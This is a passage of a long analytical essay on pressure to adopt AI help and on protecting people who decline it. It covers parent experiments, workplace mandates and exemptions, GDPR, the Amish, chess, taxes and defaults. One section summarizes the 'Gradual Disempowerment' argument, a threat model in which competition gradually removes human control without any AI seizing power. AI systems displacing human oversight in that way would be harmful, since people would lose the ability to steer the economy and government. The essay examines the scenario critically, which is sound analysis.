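In a third experiment, 200 parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was about the same in both groups. This is weak evidence because an experiment with so few parents could have missed a 10-point difference.

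The fourth experiment was better. The researchers gave 674 parents real survey results showing that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Reading the higher number didn't significantly raise parents' ratings of the AI product, reduce their support for a ban or increase the importance they placed on AI skills for their child's future. If anything, parents who read it thought critical thinking mattered more.

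That makes learning unlikely to explain most of the effect, but doesn't rule it out. The survey results moved parents' estimates of AI use by only 15 points, while the scenarios in the main experiments differed by 60. Parents in the main experiments also answered for all four scenarios together, which may have encouraged them to raise their offers from one to the next.

The study also has limits. Only about half of the people who saw a question testing their understanding of the payment rules answered it correctly, and the researchers excluded the rest. In the first experiment, 94.5% of parents already used AI themselves, so the study provides little evidence about families who avoid it. In nearly every region, more than 70% of teenagers used AI, so the 20% scenario no longer matched these families' circumstances. Winners actually received $60 and a link to the subscription page, and nobody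 could ensure that a teenager benefited.

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, PNAS version, 2026) concludes that competitive pressure can spread a technology even if most adopters would prefer a collective ban. The experiments support the claim about pressure well. The evidence that most adopters would prefer a ban is weaker, because most parents favored one only after reading about the risk, and they gave up nothing by favoring it in a survey. Even at 80% use, parents offered on average less than half the subscription's price, so the pressure they felt wouldn't have led the average parent to buy it.

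### The same argument about pills

People had a similar debate about drugs such as Ritalin and modafinil, which some healthy students and workers take to concentrate or stay awake. In 2008 the journal *Nature* informally polled its readers about them, and 1,400 people answered. One in five had used such drugs without a medical reason. Most thought healthy children shouldn't be allowed to take them, but a third said they would feel pressure to give them to their own children if others at school were taking them.

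The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the U.S. government, worried in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) that if most people in a competitive profession took a drug, those who preferred not to might feel they had to, even if no employer asked. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, the law professor Henry Greely and six colleagues argued that healthy adults should be able to use safe drugs to think better, and compared these drugs to education and sleep. But they thought employers and schools should generally not require them, with exceptions for jobs where a drug would make other people much safer.

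Others replied that thinking better isn't mainly a way to beat rivals. The philosopher Allen Buchanan compared enhancement to literacy, which is more useful to each person when others can read too. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg argued that enhancement can also benefit people who never use it, for example through an enhanced scientist's discoveries.

Both sides assumed that the drugs work. In a 2023 experiment in Australia, 40 healthy people solved difficult packing problems after taking methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), modafinil, another stimulant or a placebo. They tried harder on the drugs, but their solutions tended to be worse. People can therefore feel pressure to use something that gives them no advantage, as long as they believe it helps their rivals.

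Drugs are an imperfect comparison for AI. A drug affects the user's body, so pressure to take one is more serious than pressure to use AI. But AI can do the whole task, which no drug can, so someone who declines AI may fall much further behind than someone who declines a drug.

### When the boss decides

Vera works for herself, but most people have an employer who can require them to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the online-shopping company Shopify, told employees that using AI well was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. Teams that wanted to hire someone would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. That August, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said he had fired some engineers who hadn't started using AI coding tools and had no good reason for not doing so. Meta, which owns Facebook, told employees that in their 2026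 reviews it would assess what they had achieved with AI.

These announcements come from a few technology companies and don't show how many employees wanted to decline. Most American employers weren't in a position to require AI at that time. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a U.S. Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms employed 32% of workers. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI.

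An employer's order can end the choice for everyone in a single decision, so it isn't competitive unraveling. But a mild penalty can start unraveling. In the model, taking away a bonus worth 2 from people who decline raises adoption from 20% to 40% when *r* is 0, and from 40% to 80% when *r* is 5. The increase is larger when *r* is 5 because each person who accepts help to avoid the penalty makes declining harder for the others.

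Rewarding AI use can also cause the kind of waste that Landers and colleagues found in law firms. A manager may treat frequent AI use as a sign that an employee is adaptable, just as the partners treated long hours as a sign of hard work. Employees would then have a reason to use AI when it doesn't help. Rewarding finished work instead would avoid this, and an employee who did equally good work without AI would lose nothing.

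### Job applications

Applying for a job is closer to a pure contest. Robert Frank (2008) explains in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* that if some candidates start wearing expensive custom-tailored suits to interviews, the others become less likely to make a good impression.

An AI-written cover letter can have the same effect. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for one job, so each has a 10% chance. If an AI letter raises one candidate's chance to 19%, the other nine are left with 9% each. If all ten use AI letters, each has a 10% chance again.

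Before ChatGPT existed, the economist John Horton and two colleagues ran an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers on an online job market. They gave some of the job seekers a program that corrected the writing in their résumés, and those people were 8% more likely to get hired. Part of that may have been a real gain, since clearer résumés can help employers judge people, and the employers weren't less satisfied with the people they hired. But because only some job seekers had the program, the experiment can't show how much of the 8% would remain if everyone had it.

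*Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, examines hiring on Freelancer.com after AI made good application letters easy to write. Employers there used to strongly prefer applicants whose letters were tailored to the job. They no longer did after AI became available, presumably because a tailored letter had stopped showing effort. Galdin and Silbert estimated that if letters revealed nothing about ability, the ablest fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often than before AI, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This estimate comes from a model of one market for short jobs, but it suggests that when candidates compete using AI, employers can get worse at choosing among them, even as the candidates gain no advantage over each other.

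An able applicant who writes her own letter can't easily regain her advantage, because employers will assume an AI wrote hers too. In that respect she is worse off than Vera, whose clients know how she works.

### Competition that removes people altogether

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They consider AI well beyond today's assistants that eventually does nearly all mental work better than people. They think humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI tried to seize power, because competition would push people out of one decision after another.

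The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments mostly serve people reasonably well, partly because they need people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, who spend it on what they want. Governments depend on citizens' taxes and labor, so they have a reason to keep citizens healthy and educated. If AI did the work, companies and governments would no longer have that reason to serve people. People could still vote and boycott products, but they would have less influence because they would have less money and could not strike.

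Companies that insisted on close human oversight would be slower and more expensive than their rivals, and might go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills that AI seems likely to replace. If nobody trains copywriters because everyone expects AI to write the copy, a client who wants a human writer in ten years may not find one.

In the model of copywriters, Vera adopts AI because declining has become too costly for her. Here, though, a company's owners may prefer bankruptcy to giving up human oversight. If the company does go bankrupt, its customers go to companies without such oversight. Competition can therefore eliminate decliners even if none of them changes their mind.

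Laws could stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues think the pressures reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend money persuading voters and politicians to let them continue. A country might also worry about falling behind countries with looser rules. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI systems make more profitable use of both.

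The argument identifies a real incentive, but it doesn't show how strong that incentive will be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume technological progress will continue without interruption. Competition is also weaker in some places than others. A cheaper competitor doesn't force a public hospital to close, and a rich company can keep a slow human procedure for decades. Most American firms were managing without AI in January 2026. That is some evidence that the pressure was still moderate in most industries, although most people also decline in the first rounds of the model.

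### What if AI is simply useful?

High adoption doesn't prove that anyone is in a race, because just as many people might use AI without one. Suppose using AI were worth 4 to each copywriter instead of 2, and adopters did no harm to decliners. Then 40% would use AI, the same share as when it is worth 2 and *r* is 5. But the average result would rise from 5 to 5.8 instead of falling to 3.8, and nobody would be worse off than before.

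Much AI use, including help with tax returns, probably involves no competition. If Ruth declines help with her return, she loses only the afternoon it could have saved her, so it would make no sense to protect her from competitors.

*Assume the Positional*, a critique of Robert Frank's work, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that Frank overstates the case for government action, because various mechanisms reduce the waste from competing for them. In one possible mechanism, which Frank himself describes, people who care a lot about rank work for different firms from people who don't. Copywriters who hate AI could similarly form an agency for clients who want human writing, but this would work only if enough clients wanted it and could trust that they were getting it.

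But people who decline AI can lose more than the benefits they turn down, even when AI is simply useful. Suppose Vera charges $200 for a page that takes her four hours. With AI, her competitors need only two hours, and competition between them brings the price down to $100. Vera writes as well and as fast as ever, but she now earns $25 an hour instead of $50. Her clients save the $100 she loses on each page, so nothing is wasted there, and AI saves two hours of work on every page her competitors write.

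Vera's loss is real, so people are wrong to say that decliners give up only the benefits of AI. But it doesn't prove that everyone would be better off without AI. Mill would have said that she has no right to the old price. A society might still want to help her out of fairness or kindness, as it helps people who lose their jobs to imports, while her former clients go on paying the lower price.

### Telling the two kinds of gain apart

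A good first step is to imagine that everyone uses AI for the same task and to ask what is left of the gain:

| Use of AI | If everyone does it | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a tax return | Everyone saves an afternoon | Real |
| Spotting tumors on scans | More patients get early treatment | Real |
| Polishing a job application | There are no more jobs than before, but writing takes less time | Mostly positional |
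| Homework in a class with a fixed number of top grades | The same number get top grades, and some learn less | Positional |
| Writing advertisements | Clients pay less, but some ads only cancel out a rival's | Mixed |

Frank's choice between two worlds can also be adapted to AI. If Vera could spend either four hours on her tax return while others spend two, or six hours while others spend eight, she would probably choose four. If a job applicant could send either a very good letter while others send excellent ones, or a decent letter while others send poor ones, she should choose the decent letter, because it is more likely to get her the job.

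Answers to such questions are only as reliable as people's understanding of the task. A parent may think AI gives her child a real advantage when it only improves the homework. It therefore helps to measure results that don't depend on rank, such as what students can do without AI or how many patients recover. If everyone's grades rise but nobody can do more mathematics, the gain was positional or didn't exist.

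If people will pay more for AI when others have it, but don't think the product is any better, they are probably afraid of falling behind. That explanation is more likely if they would also vote in secret, like the hockey players, to give it up together. But a vote can mislead, because Vera might vote against AI just to keep her price at $200, and her clients wouldn't be voting.

Many uses have both kinds of gain, and the proportions can change. A student who learns Spanish with good AI hints can talk to more people, even if her classmates learn it too, but she may also be competing with them for a university place. Help from a superintelligence could bring real gains so large that anyone who declined it would produce far less than those who accepted. But if everyone received a generous income whatever they produced, Vera could write one slow draft a week and still live well. She would have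 to compete only for things that can't be made more plentiful, such as a house on a particular beach or readers' attention.

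## How can people who decline be protected without denying help to others?

A generous income for everyone would let Vera write as slowly as she likes, but no country pays one. Banning AI from copywriting would protect her sooner, but it would hurt copywriters who like using it and clients who pay less because of it. Several remedies fall between a ban and leaving everyone to compete, and the narrowest is to let an individual refuse AI help.

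### Two exemptions from AI at work

David Durman edits grant applications at the University of Kentucky and checks that they follow the funders' rules. He has been a humanist for about 30 years, following a belief system that has no god and centers on human well-being. He thinks that handing his decisions to generative AI would make him less able to act morally. In August 2026, with help from the American Humanist Association, he asked the university to exempt him from using generative AI, and the university agreed on September 25.

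The title of Tom's Hardware's *Man granted first-of-its-kind religious exemption against mandatory AI use at work* is misleading, because the University of Kentucky had never required Durman to use AI. It had only begun encouraging employees to do so, according to Mollman (2026) in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*. Durman expected a requirement later and wanted to object before it came because he didn't want to "appear disingenuous after the fact," as he explains in WVXU's *Why a University of Kentucky administrator sought one of the first religious exemptions* (2026).

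The exemption covers only his own use of AI. He may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that use it.

Durman got the idea from Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina. Maus practices Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religion with no fixed creed. Her employer exempted her from using AI in May 2026 after she raised religious, environmental and ethical objections. She now writes her code by hand, according to National Law Review's *When Use of Artificial Intelligence Conflicts With Employees’ Sincerely Held Religious Beliefs*.

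Durman relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires American employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this causes "undue hardship." The law also protects moral beliefs that people hold as strongly as religious ones. Employers could once refuse an accommodation that had more than a trivial cost. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, they must show that it would result in substantial increased costs for their particular business.

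Nobody knows how courts would apply this to AI. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) points out that neither case sets a precedent, because both employers agreed to the exemptions. *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a case in which a jury awarded over half a million dollars in 2015 after a coal company refused to accommodate an evangelical worker, who believed that its hand scanner would leave him with the "mark of the beast." But the scanner only recorded his hours, which a company can do in other ways at little cost, while replacing the work an AI does could cost much more.

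### What an exemption leaves out

An exemption stops an employer from punishing someone for refusing AI, but it doesn't make her faster. Suppose Durman finishes 10 grant applications a month and a colleague with AI finishes 11. The university could hardly call the difference a substantial cost. If better AI let the colleague finish 30, the university would need three people working at Durman's pace to match the colleague's output, and it might well prove hardship.

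The university has already said it may review accommodations as technology and jobs change. Michael Steinberg, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that an accommodation might be reasonable today and unreasonable for the same employer a year from now. So legal protection for people who decline AI gets weaker as AI gets better, which is also when declining puts them at a greater disadvantage.

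Even while the exemption lasts, a colleague who works faster with AI may get the promotion. *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 37% of workers worried about falling behind their colleagues if they didn't use AI. A right to refuse wouldn't do much to keep them from falling behind.

An exemption from using AI can hurt the employer by slowing work down, or burden colleagues who have to pick up the rest. Durman's exemption seems to have done little of either. Mehta (2026), in *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work*, says it was approved because it changed neither his output nor anyone else's use of AI. Engineers may find exemptions harder to get, since AI is more central to their jobs.

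Most people who decline AI help wouldn't qualify for an accommodation under Title VII, which doesn't protect personal preferences or political and economic views. Vera, for example, declines because she likes writing by hand. She is also self-employed, so she would have to ask her clients for an accommodation, and they can hire someone else.

A broader right could protect any employee who does the job equally well without AI, whatever her reasons. This would burden employers little, and nobody would have to judge whether her beliefs were sincere. National Law Review already advises employers to distinguish duties that require AI from those where it is merely preferred or more efficient. But this right would not protect someone who falls behind without AI either.

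### A right to deal with a person

People who decline AI help can still be subject to decisions that businesses and governments make with AI. A bank's program might turn down Frank's loan application, for example, even if he never uses AI himself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people some protection against decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects.

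Under Article 22, a company may leave such a decision to a computer only if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorizes it. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that suitable safeguards must still be in place, which may include a right to have a human step in.

Scholars disagree about whether people have to invoke this protection. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) describes two readings of Article 22, as a prohibition on such decisions or as a right that people can exercise. If it is a prohibition, the bank must involve a human even if Frank has never heard of the GDPR, but if it is only a right, he may have to ask the bank to do so. The law is also under revision. EU governments agreed on a negotiating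 position in October 2026, but according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament has its own position.

A human decision can also be nearly useless. Suppose a bank employee has two minutes for each file and accepts the program's recommendation 99 times out of 100. Frank would hardly be getting a second opinion, even though a person signed his rejection. For the right to be useful, the employee needs enough time to read his file and enough authority to overrule the program.

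Article 22 doesn't keep human services open either. Frank's tax adviser had to close because half the clients left, and a right to see an adviser is useless if there isn't one. With 300 clients paying $200 each, the office would take in $60,000, half of what it costs to run. A town with 12,000 households could cover the other $60,000 at $5 per household. People who prefer AI would pay for a service they don't use, but they could keep using AI.

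If only 30 clients were left, the subsidy would be $114,000, or $3,800 per client. The town might then cut the opening hours until even Frank gave up. Paying for human help with pensions or medical decisions would be easier to defend, because a mistake there is serious and some people can't use the alternative.

### How Amish districts choose technology

The Amish protect their way of life by refusing things as a group. A church district usually has 20 to 40 families, and its rules, called the *Ordnung*, are largely unwritten. Twice a year, before communion, the ministers review the rules and ask the baptized men and women whether they agree.

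New technology often arrives when a few members start using it. The leaders watch how it affects families and neighbors, and the district may eventually accept it, forbid it or allow it with conditions. For example, many districts forbid phones in the house but allow a shared one in a shed down the lane. Members may not own cars, but they can usually hire a driver. A district a few miles away may have different rules. Such rules are much like a setting that varies by area of life, except that the group chooses it.

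A shared rule against owning cars keeps friends, shops and church within reach of a horse and buggy for everyone in the district. If one family gave up its car while everyone else kept theirs, it would live too far from these places and people. In terms of the copywriters' model, members lose much less by declining when their neighbors decline too.

But the rule doesn't protect them from outside competition. Amish farmers sell milk at the same prices as farmers with far more machinery, and land has become expensive. In many settlements, most men now work in construction or small shops instead. A village without AI could likewise spare its residents from competing with each other, but they would still need to sell something to people who use AI, and furniture might sell better than tax preparation.

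Members themselves bear the burden of these rules, giving up convenience, some careers and usually any schooling after eighth grade. In principle they do so voluntarily, because people join the church by being baptized, typically in their late teens or early twenties. Someone who leaves before baptism can normally stay on good terms with the family, but leaving afterwards breaks a vow, and in many districts relatives will then no longer eat at the same table as the person who left or accept a ride from them.

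Around 85% of Amish children eventually join the church. Many of them surely like the life, but we can't tell how many from this figure. A 19-year-old with eight years of schooling and no friends outside the church is legally free to leave, but she would have to give up nearly everything she knows. Outside employers are also becoming less willing to hire people without a diploma.

### Chess without computers

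Chess players have found a way to protect human competition that requires much less of them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human. People still play chess, and tournaments still award prizes to the best human. Chess.com, the largest chess website, has more than 200 million registered members.

Chess bans computer help only during the game. Major tournaments ban phones from the playing area and may scan players for devices. Analysts also compare a player's moves with a computer's, since someone who matches the computer far more often than players of similar strength may be cheating. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and the international chess federation banned him for six years.

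Banning computer help in face-to-face chess tournaments doesn't require anyone else to give up computers. Fans follow games with a program that shows who is ahead, and the main federation for correspondence chess lets its players consult programs. Enforcing the ban costs money, however, and subjects players to searches and suspicion.

Banning computer help during chess games doesn't fully protect a grandmaster who refuses to use computers at all. Top players spend hours preparing openings with them, so she would regularly face moves that her opponent had already analyzed at home.

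Chess players also had an advantage that Vera lacks. Fans pay to see which person wins, and a computer can't provide that. Vera's clients want an advertisement that sells shoes. She might enjoy a contest for unaided copywriters, but it wouldn't pay her rent unless clients cared how she had written the copy.

Schools are more like chess, because a teacher wants to know what the student can do. Some universities have gone back to handwritten exams. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of the blue booklets American students use for these exams had risen by 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley. With supervised exams, students can practice with or without AI and still be compared fairly. These exams don't work for students who can't write by hand or read print, unless they can use tools that give them access without answering the questions.

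Take-home essays are much harder to police. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students have an AI write theirs, and a detection program catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the honest students. Then 18 of the 108 accused students, or one in six, are innocent. A course without AI would therefore do better to have students write in class, or to admit only those who want to work without AI and so have less reason to cheat. But if its students compete on grades with students from other courses, their choice may put them at a disadvantage by lowering their marks.

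### Islands with different rules

Scott Alexander extended the idea of separate communities to whole societies in his 2014 essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*. He imagines a large group of islands where people who want the same kind of society can settle together and write their own rules, so very strict and very permissive islands can exist side by side. The idea is close to Nozick's framework of voluntary communities, but Alexander says more about what a central government would have to do.

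That government would keep islands from attacking or polluting each other. It would also make sure that residents can leave and that children learn about the other islands, since nobody chooses where to be born. One island might allow every kind of AI help, another might restrict it to medicine, and a third might ban it. The ban on the third island would not reduce the help available on the first.

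People who want to live without AI would be well protected on an island without it, as long as enough of them wanted the same thing. But those whose families wanted to live elsewhere would be separated from them. If Ruth moved to such an island and her children didn't, she could write her own letters every Sunday but would rarely see the people she writes to. Residents would also have to accept all of an island's rules together. Ruth wants AI for her taxes but not for her letters, and she may not find an island whose rules suit her on both.

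Islands could also compete with one another, and if those with AI grew much richer, they could buy land elsewhere, attract the best doctors and set prices that nobody else could afford. If its neighbors had a superintelligence, an island without AI might depend entirely on their goodwill. The central government would therefore have to be strong enough to protect that island, and it would be the one institution people couldn't leave by moving.

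### When does a group choose for its members?

Suppose Vera and 20 other copywriters form an agency that promises clients human writing. They agree not to use AI for work, and anyone who does has to leave. The rule takes an option away from Vera but gives her a better one, because clients can trust the agency's promise more easily than hers. It protects her choice because she joined as an adult who knew what working with AI was like, she helped write the rule, and she can leave with a month's notice and her savings.

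Suppose a daughter grows up in a village that bans AI. She never agreed to the rule, has never tried the alternative and would lose her family by leaving. The rule replaces her own choice, even if its wording is the same as the agency's. The village could give her more of a choice by teaching her skills that outsiders value, letting her live elsewhere for a year and staying in contact if she doesn't come back. The Amish do part of this by waiting until people are adults to baptize them.

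These changes might destroy the village, because more people might go if leaving were easy. That would be a loss for those who stay, since they can't have a village by themselves. But they have no claim on someone who remains only because she can't afford to go. A government could reasonably leave the adults' rule alone and insist that the daughter get schooling and, if she leaves, some money to start a new life.

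The rule's scope also matters. If a group forbids something its members could do privately without affecting each other, it is probably deciding for them how to live. The agency has a reason to ban AI from the copy it sells, but no reason to ask whether Vera uses it for her taxes. A ban in the village school might help all the pupils concentrate, but a ban on an AI that reads a blind man his mail would not protect anyone else's choice.

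### Caps, taxes and guaranteed income

Most people who decline AI help will never join such a village or agency, so they would need measures that apply more widely. One is a cap on how many entries each person may submit to a competition. In 2025 the U.S. National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year because AI had made it easy to produce many of them. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

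The agency can enforce its limit of six applications per scientist without detecting AI. A scientist who writes her own applications no longer competes with 40 from one rival, though AI may still improve all six of his (the agency separately refuses applications that AI has substantially written). The limit also makes scientists with more than six good ideas wait to submit the rest. A cap needs an organizer who can enforce it, such as a funding agency or a school. Many parents in the subscription experiments wanted AI banned for every student, and a school could partly meet that wish by limiting AI use in graded work while still allowing AI tutoring. Vera's market has no organizer to enforce a cap, and each client gains by asking for another draft.

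A tax doesn't need an organizer for each contest. Robert Frank has long proposed a progressive consumption tax, which taxes what people spend instead of what they earn, at rates that rise with spending. If everyone then built a smaller mansion, the same person would still have the biggest one. This plan suits AI help badly because the help is so cheap. An assistant that costs $20 a month and saves a copywriter two hours on every page would still be a bargain at $100. A tax on the assistant would also apply to both cover letters and tax returns, so Ruth would pay more for help that harms nobody.

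The copywriters' model shows how the measures differ. AI was worth 2 to everyone, and when competition had a strength of 8, even Vera, who values unaided work at 7, used AI. The table adds a colleague who gets no value from working unaided, and the government is assumed to share any tax revenue equally.

| Measure | Share using AI | Average result | Vera | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
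| Tax of 1 on using AI | 50% | 2.75 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Tax of 2 on using AI | 0% | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Competition half as strong | 33% | 4.2 | 5.7 | 2 |

The tax of 2 has the best average, but it works like a ban and takes away everything the colleague gained from AI. Halving the strength of competition helps Vera nearly as much and leaves the colleague no worse off. The table leaves out the clients, who might have to pay more or wait longer under any of these measures, and the downsides of weakening the competition.

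A cap could weaken competition by limiting how much a faster rival can gain. Income support could also weaken it, by making a lost client matter less. If Vera's rent were already paid, she might accept losing half her clients to write the way she likes. Her colleague would also receive the payment and could keep using AI.

There is some evidence that people use such payments to work less. In an American trial with results published in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. The effect was modest, and the trial didn't measure whether anyone had chosen a slower way of working. Paying $1,000 a month to some 260 million American adults would cost over $3 trillion a year. Taxpayers, including many who use AI and would rather keep the money, would have to cover it.

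A superintelligence could make a society rich enough to pay much more than that. But people who lived on these payments would depend on whoever controlled the wealth to keep paying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes, which is a reason to doubt that the payments would last.

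## What should the default be, and what should no one be able to switch off?

Caps, taxes and guaranteed payments could make it easier for Vera to stick to her choice, but many people will never choose. People who want personal settings therefore have to agree on a default. They also have to agree on which protections no one can switch off, because those apply to everyone.

### How much defaults matter

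The best-known evidence comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company where employees used to sign up for the retirement plan themselves. The company then began enrolling new employees unless they refused. Fifteen months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new employees and 11 points higher overall, according to a summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues. Many new employees also kept the company's default of saving 3% of their pay in a cautious fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. The default may therefore have kept some people from saving more.

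Columbia Business School describes a review of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, in which making an option the default shifted choices by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. An effect of that size would, for example, raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about three quarters. Another review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimates the effect at 0.58, with a margin of error from 0.17 to 1.00. Both figures may be too high, because *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues that nudges, including defaults, may be much weaker than published studies suggest, partly because journals prefer studies that find an effect.

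The effect of a default can also shrink over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic saving. A projection from employees' first year suggested that saving rose by 2.6% of income, but the gain was only 0.6% once the researchers accounted for what happened later. Employees who had to sign up themselves partly caught up, and people who left their jobs cashed out 42% of the money. Across 21 plans that raised each employee's saving rate every year unless the employee objected, only 43% of employees went along with the first increase and 29% with the third.

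People override defaults, particularly when they can see the cost in their paychecks, but a person whose Spanish gets slightly worse each month has no such reminder.

### AI features that are already on

In February 2026 Mozilla added a page to its Firefox browser where users could block all generative AI features or switch off individual ones. Mozilla promised in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that these choices would survive updates. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, the company's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), reports that over the following months about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. He thinks these figures don't show that people love AI. Many users may not know the page exists, and someone who never opens the chatbot in the sidebar has little reason to block it.

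Website owners also seem to keep default settings, even when these protect them from AI. Owners can add a line to their site asking developers not to train AI on its contents. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries. The line appeared on 60% to 95% of a web platform's sites when the platform added it by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. Owners choose their platforms, so differences between the owners may explain part of this gap. But on the Czech list, defaults set by platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of all refusals of AI training, so those refusals are weak evidence of what website owners want.

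Defaults can also cost people money. From January 2025 Microsoft added its AI assistant Copilot to existing subscriptions to programs such as Word and Excel. When a subscription ended, Microsoft moved the customer to a more expensive plan unless the customer acted. In Britain the annual plan cost £25 more than the version without the new features. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is investigating whether Microsoft misled customers, but has reached no conclusion. Australia's regulator accused the company of misleading about 2.7 million customers. Maruccia reports in *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users* that Microsoft admitted it could have been clearer about the cheaper plan, which it had mentioned to people who tried to cancel.

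### Opt-in, opt-out or asking everyone

A company can avoid a default by requiring an *active choice*, where people must answer before they can continue. In 2009 the economist Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reported on a company that had required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Enrollment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees could ignore the question.

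Suppose AI help with letters would suit 60 people out of 100 and not the other 40. Under either default, 70% of each group never change the setting, while the rest choose correctly. Under active choice everyone answers, but one person in five gets it wrong:

| Rule | Go without help that would suit them | Get help that doesn't suit them |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 42 | 0 |
| Opt-out | 0 | 28 |
| Active choice | 12 | 8 |

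Providing help unless people opt out leads to fewer mistakes here than providing it only when they opt in. But if unwanted help does twice as much damage as missing help, opt-in works better. Asking everyone to choose works best unless people answer very badly.

Each rule also fails different people. Opt-in leaves out people like the California students who had failed a course and were the least likely to log on for tutoring. Opt-out gives unwanted help to people who are too busy to refuse it or don't know they can. Active choice works badly for people who can't answer, such as Ruth after her stroke, and for people who click whatever closes the window.

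Carroll and his colleagues concluded that active choice works best when people differ a lot and tend to put off decisions, while a default works better when people don't understand the choice. People want very different amounts of AI help, but they often misjudge how it affects their skills. An assistant could therefore ask Ruth whether she wants to learn Spanish or just needs the translation, because she knows the answer, and use a default for how it teaches her.

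It should also wait to ask about Spanish until she first uses it for Spanish, instead of asking about every area of life on the first day. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) points out that most commercial AI writing tools let people accept all suggestions at once. A setup page with forty questions would probably soon get an "accept all" button too.

### Who should pick the default?

Developers know the most about how people use their products, but many of them earn more when people use AI more. They also have reason to care about defaults. KGI (2026), a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, notes that Google pays other companies to make its search engine the default, and that its default deals now cover AI assistants too.

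In September 2026 the CMA proposed that Google ask Android and Chrome users every year which search service they want, with AI assistants among the options. A final decision was due by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *UK regulator toughens Google choice screen proposals as AI assistants rise*). Google had objected that frequent prompts would annoy people and had offered a switch in the device's settings instead (Reuters, 2026, *Google to allow AI opt-out to ease UK competition concerns*). Google is probably right about the annoyance, but the Firefox and website figures suggest that few people would use a switch they had to find for themselves.

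It might be better if an independent body chose the defaults for features that start by themselves, raise the price or affect learning. It could explain the options to a random sample of new users, require them to choose, and make the most popular choice the default for everyone else. If the sample split evenly, the default could be the option easier to reverse. Developers would still choose minor defaults, such as how warm an assistant sounds.

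This method would reproduce the sample's mistakes. A regulator might also be too cautious, because newspapers report on a person an AI harmed but not on a thousand people who never discovered it could help them. The body should therefore publish what happens to people who keep its default, including what they can still do without AI.

### Help that nobody can refuse alone

Suppose a large asteroid is heading for Earth and a superintelligence can deflect it. Irene despises AI help, but the AI can't respect her refusal without leaving everyone else unprotected too. Economists call this sort of benefit a public good. Voluntary payment is a poor way to provide public goods, because people who pay nothing get the same benefit.

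An asteroid strike is a clear example of the senseless death that Soares wanted to end, so nearly everyone would agree to prevent it. But being unable to choose separately means only that people have to decide together, and they might decide against some kinds of help. For example, a superintelligence could cool the planet by dimming sunlight, which would also affect everyone, and many people might reasonably vote no.

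Some protection from a pandemic can be left to individual choice. If each infected person would otherwise infect four others, an outbreak shrinks once more than three quarters of people are immune, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average. With a perfect vaccine, almost a quarter of people could decline it, provided they didn't all live in the same place. For measles, where one person can infect about 15 others, only about 7% could decline. If an AI found a new virus in sewage and stopped it before it spread, it would protect everyone without injecting anyone. Early detection could therefore be a protection no one can switch off, while vaccination stayed voluntary as long as enough people were immune.

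### Attack, sudden harm and the way back

Protection from attack is the easiest remaining candidate to justify. If a thief used an AI to empty Ruth's bank account, her own AI could stop him even if she had refused all help, because he has no right to her money.

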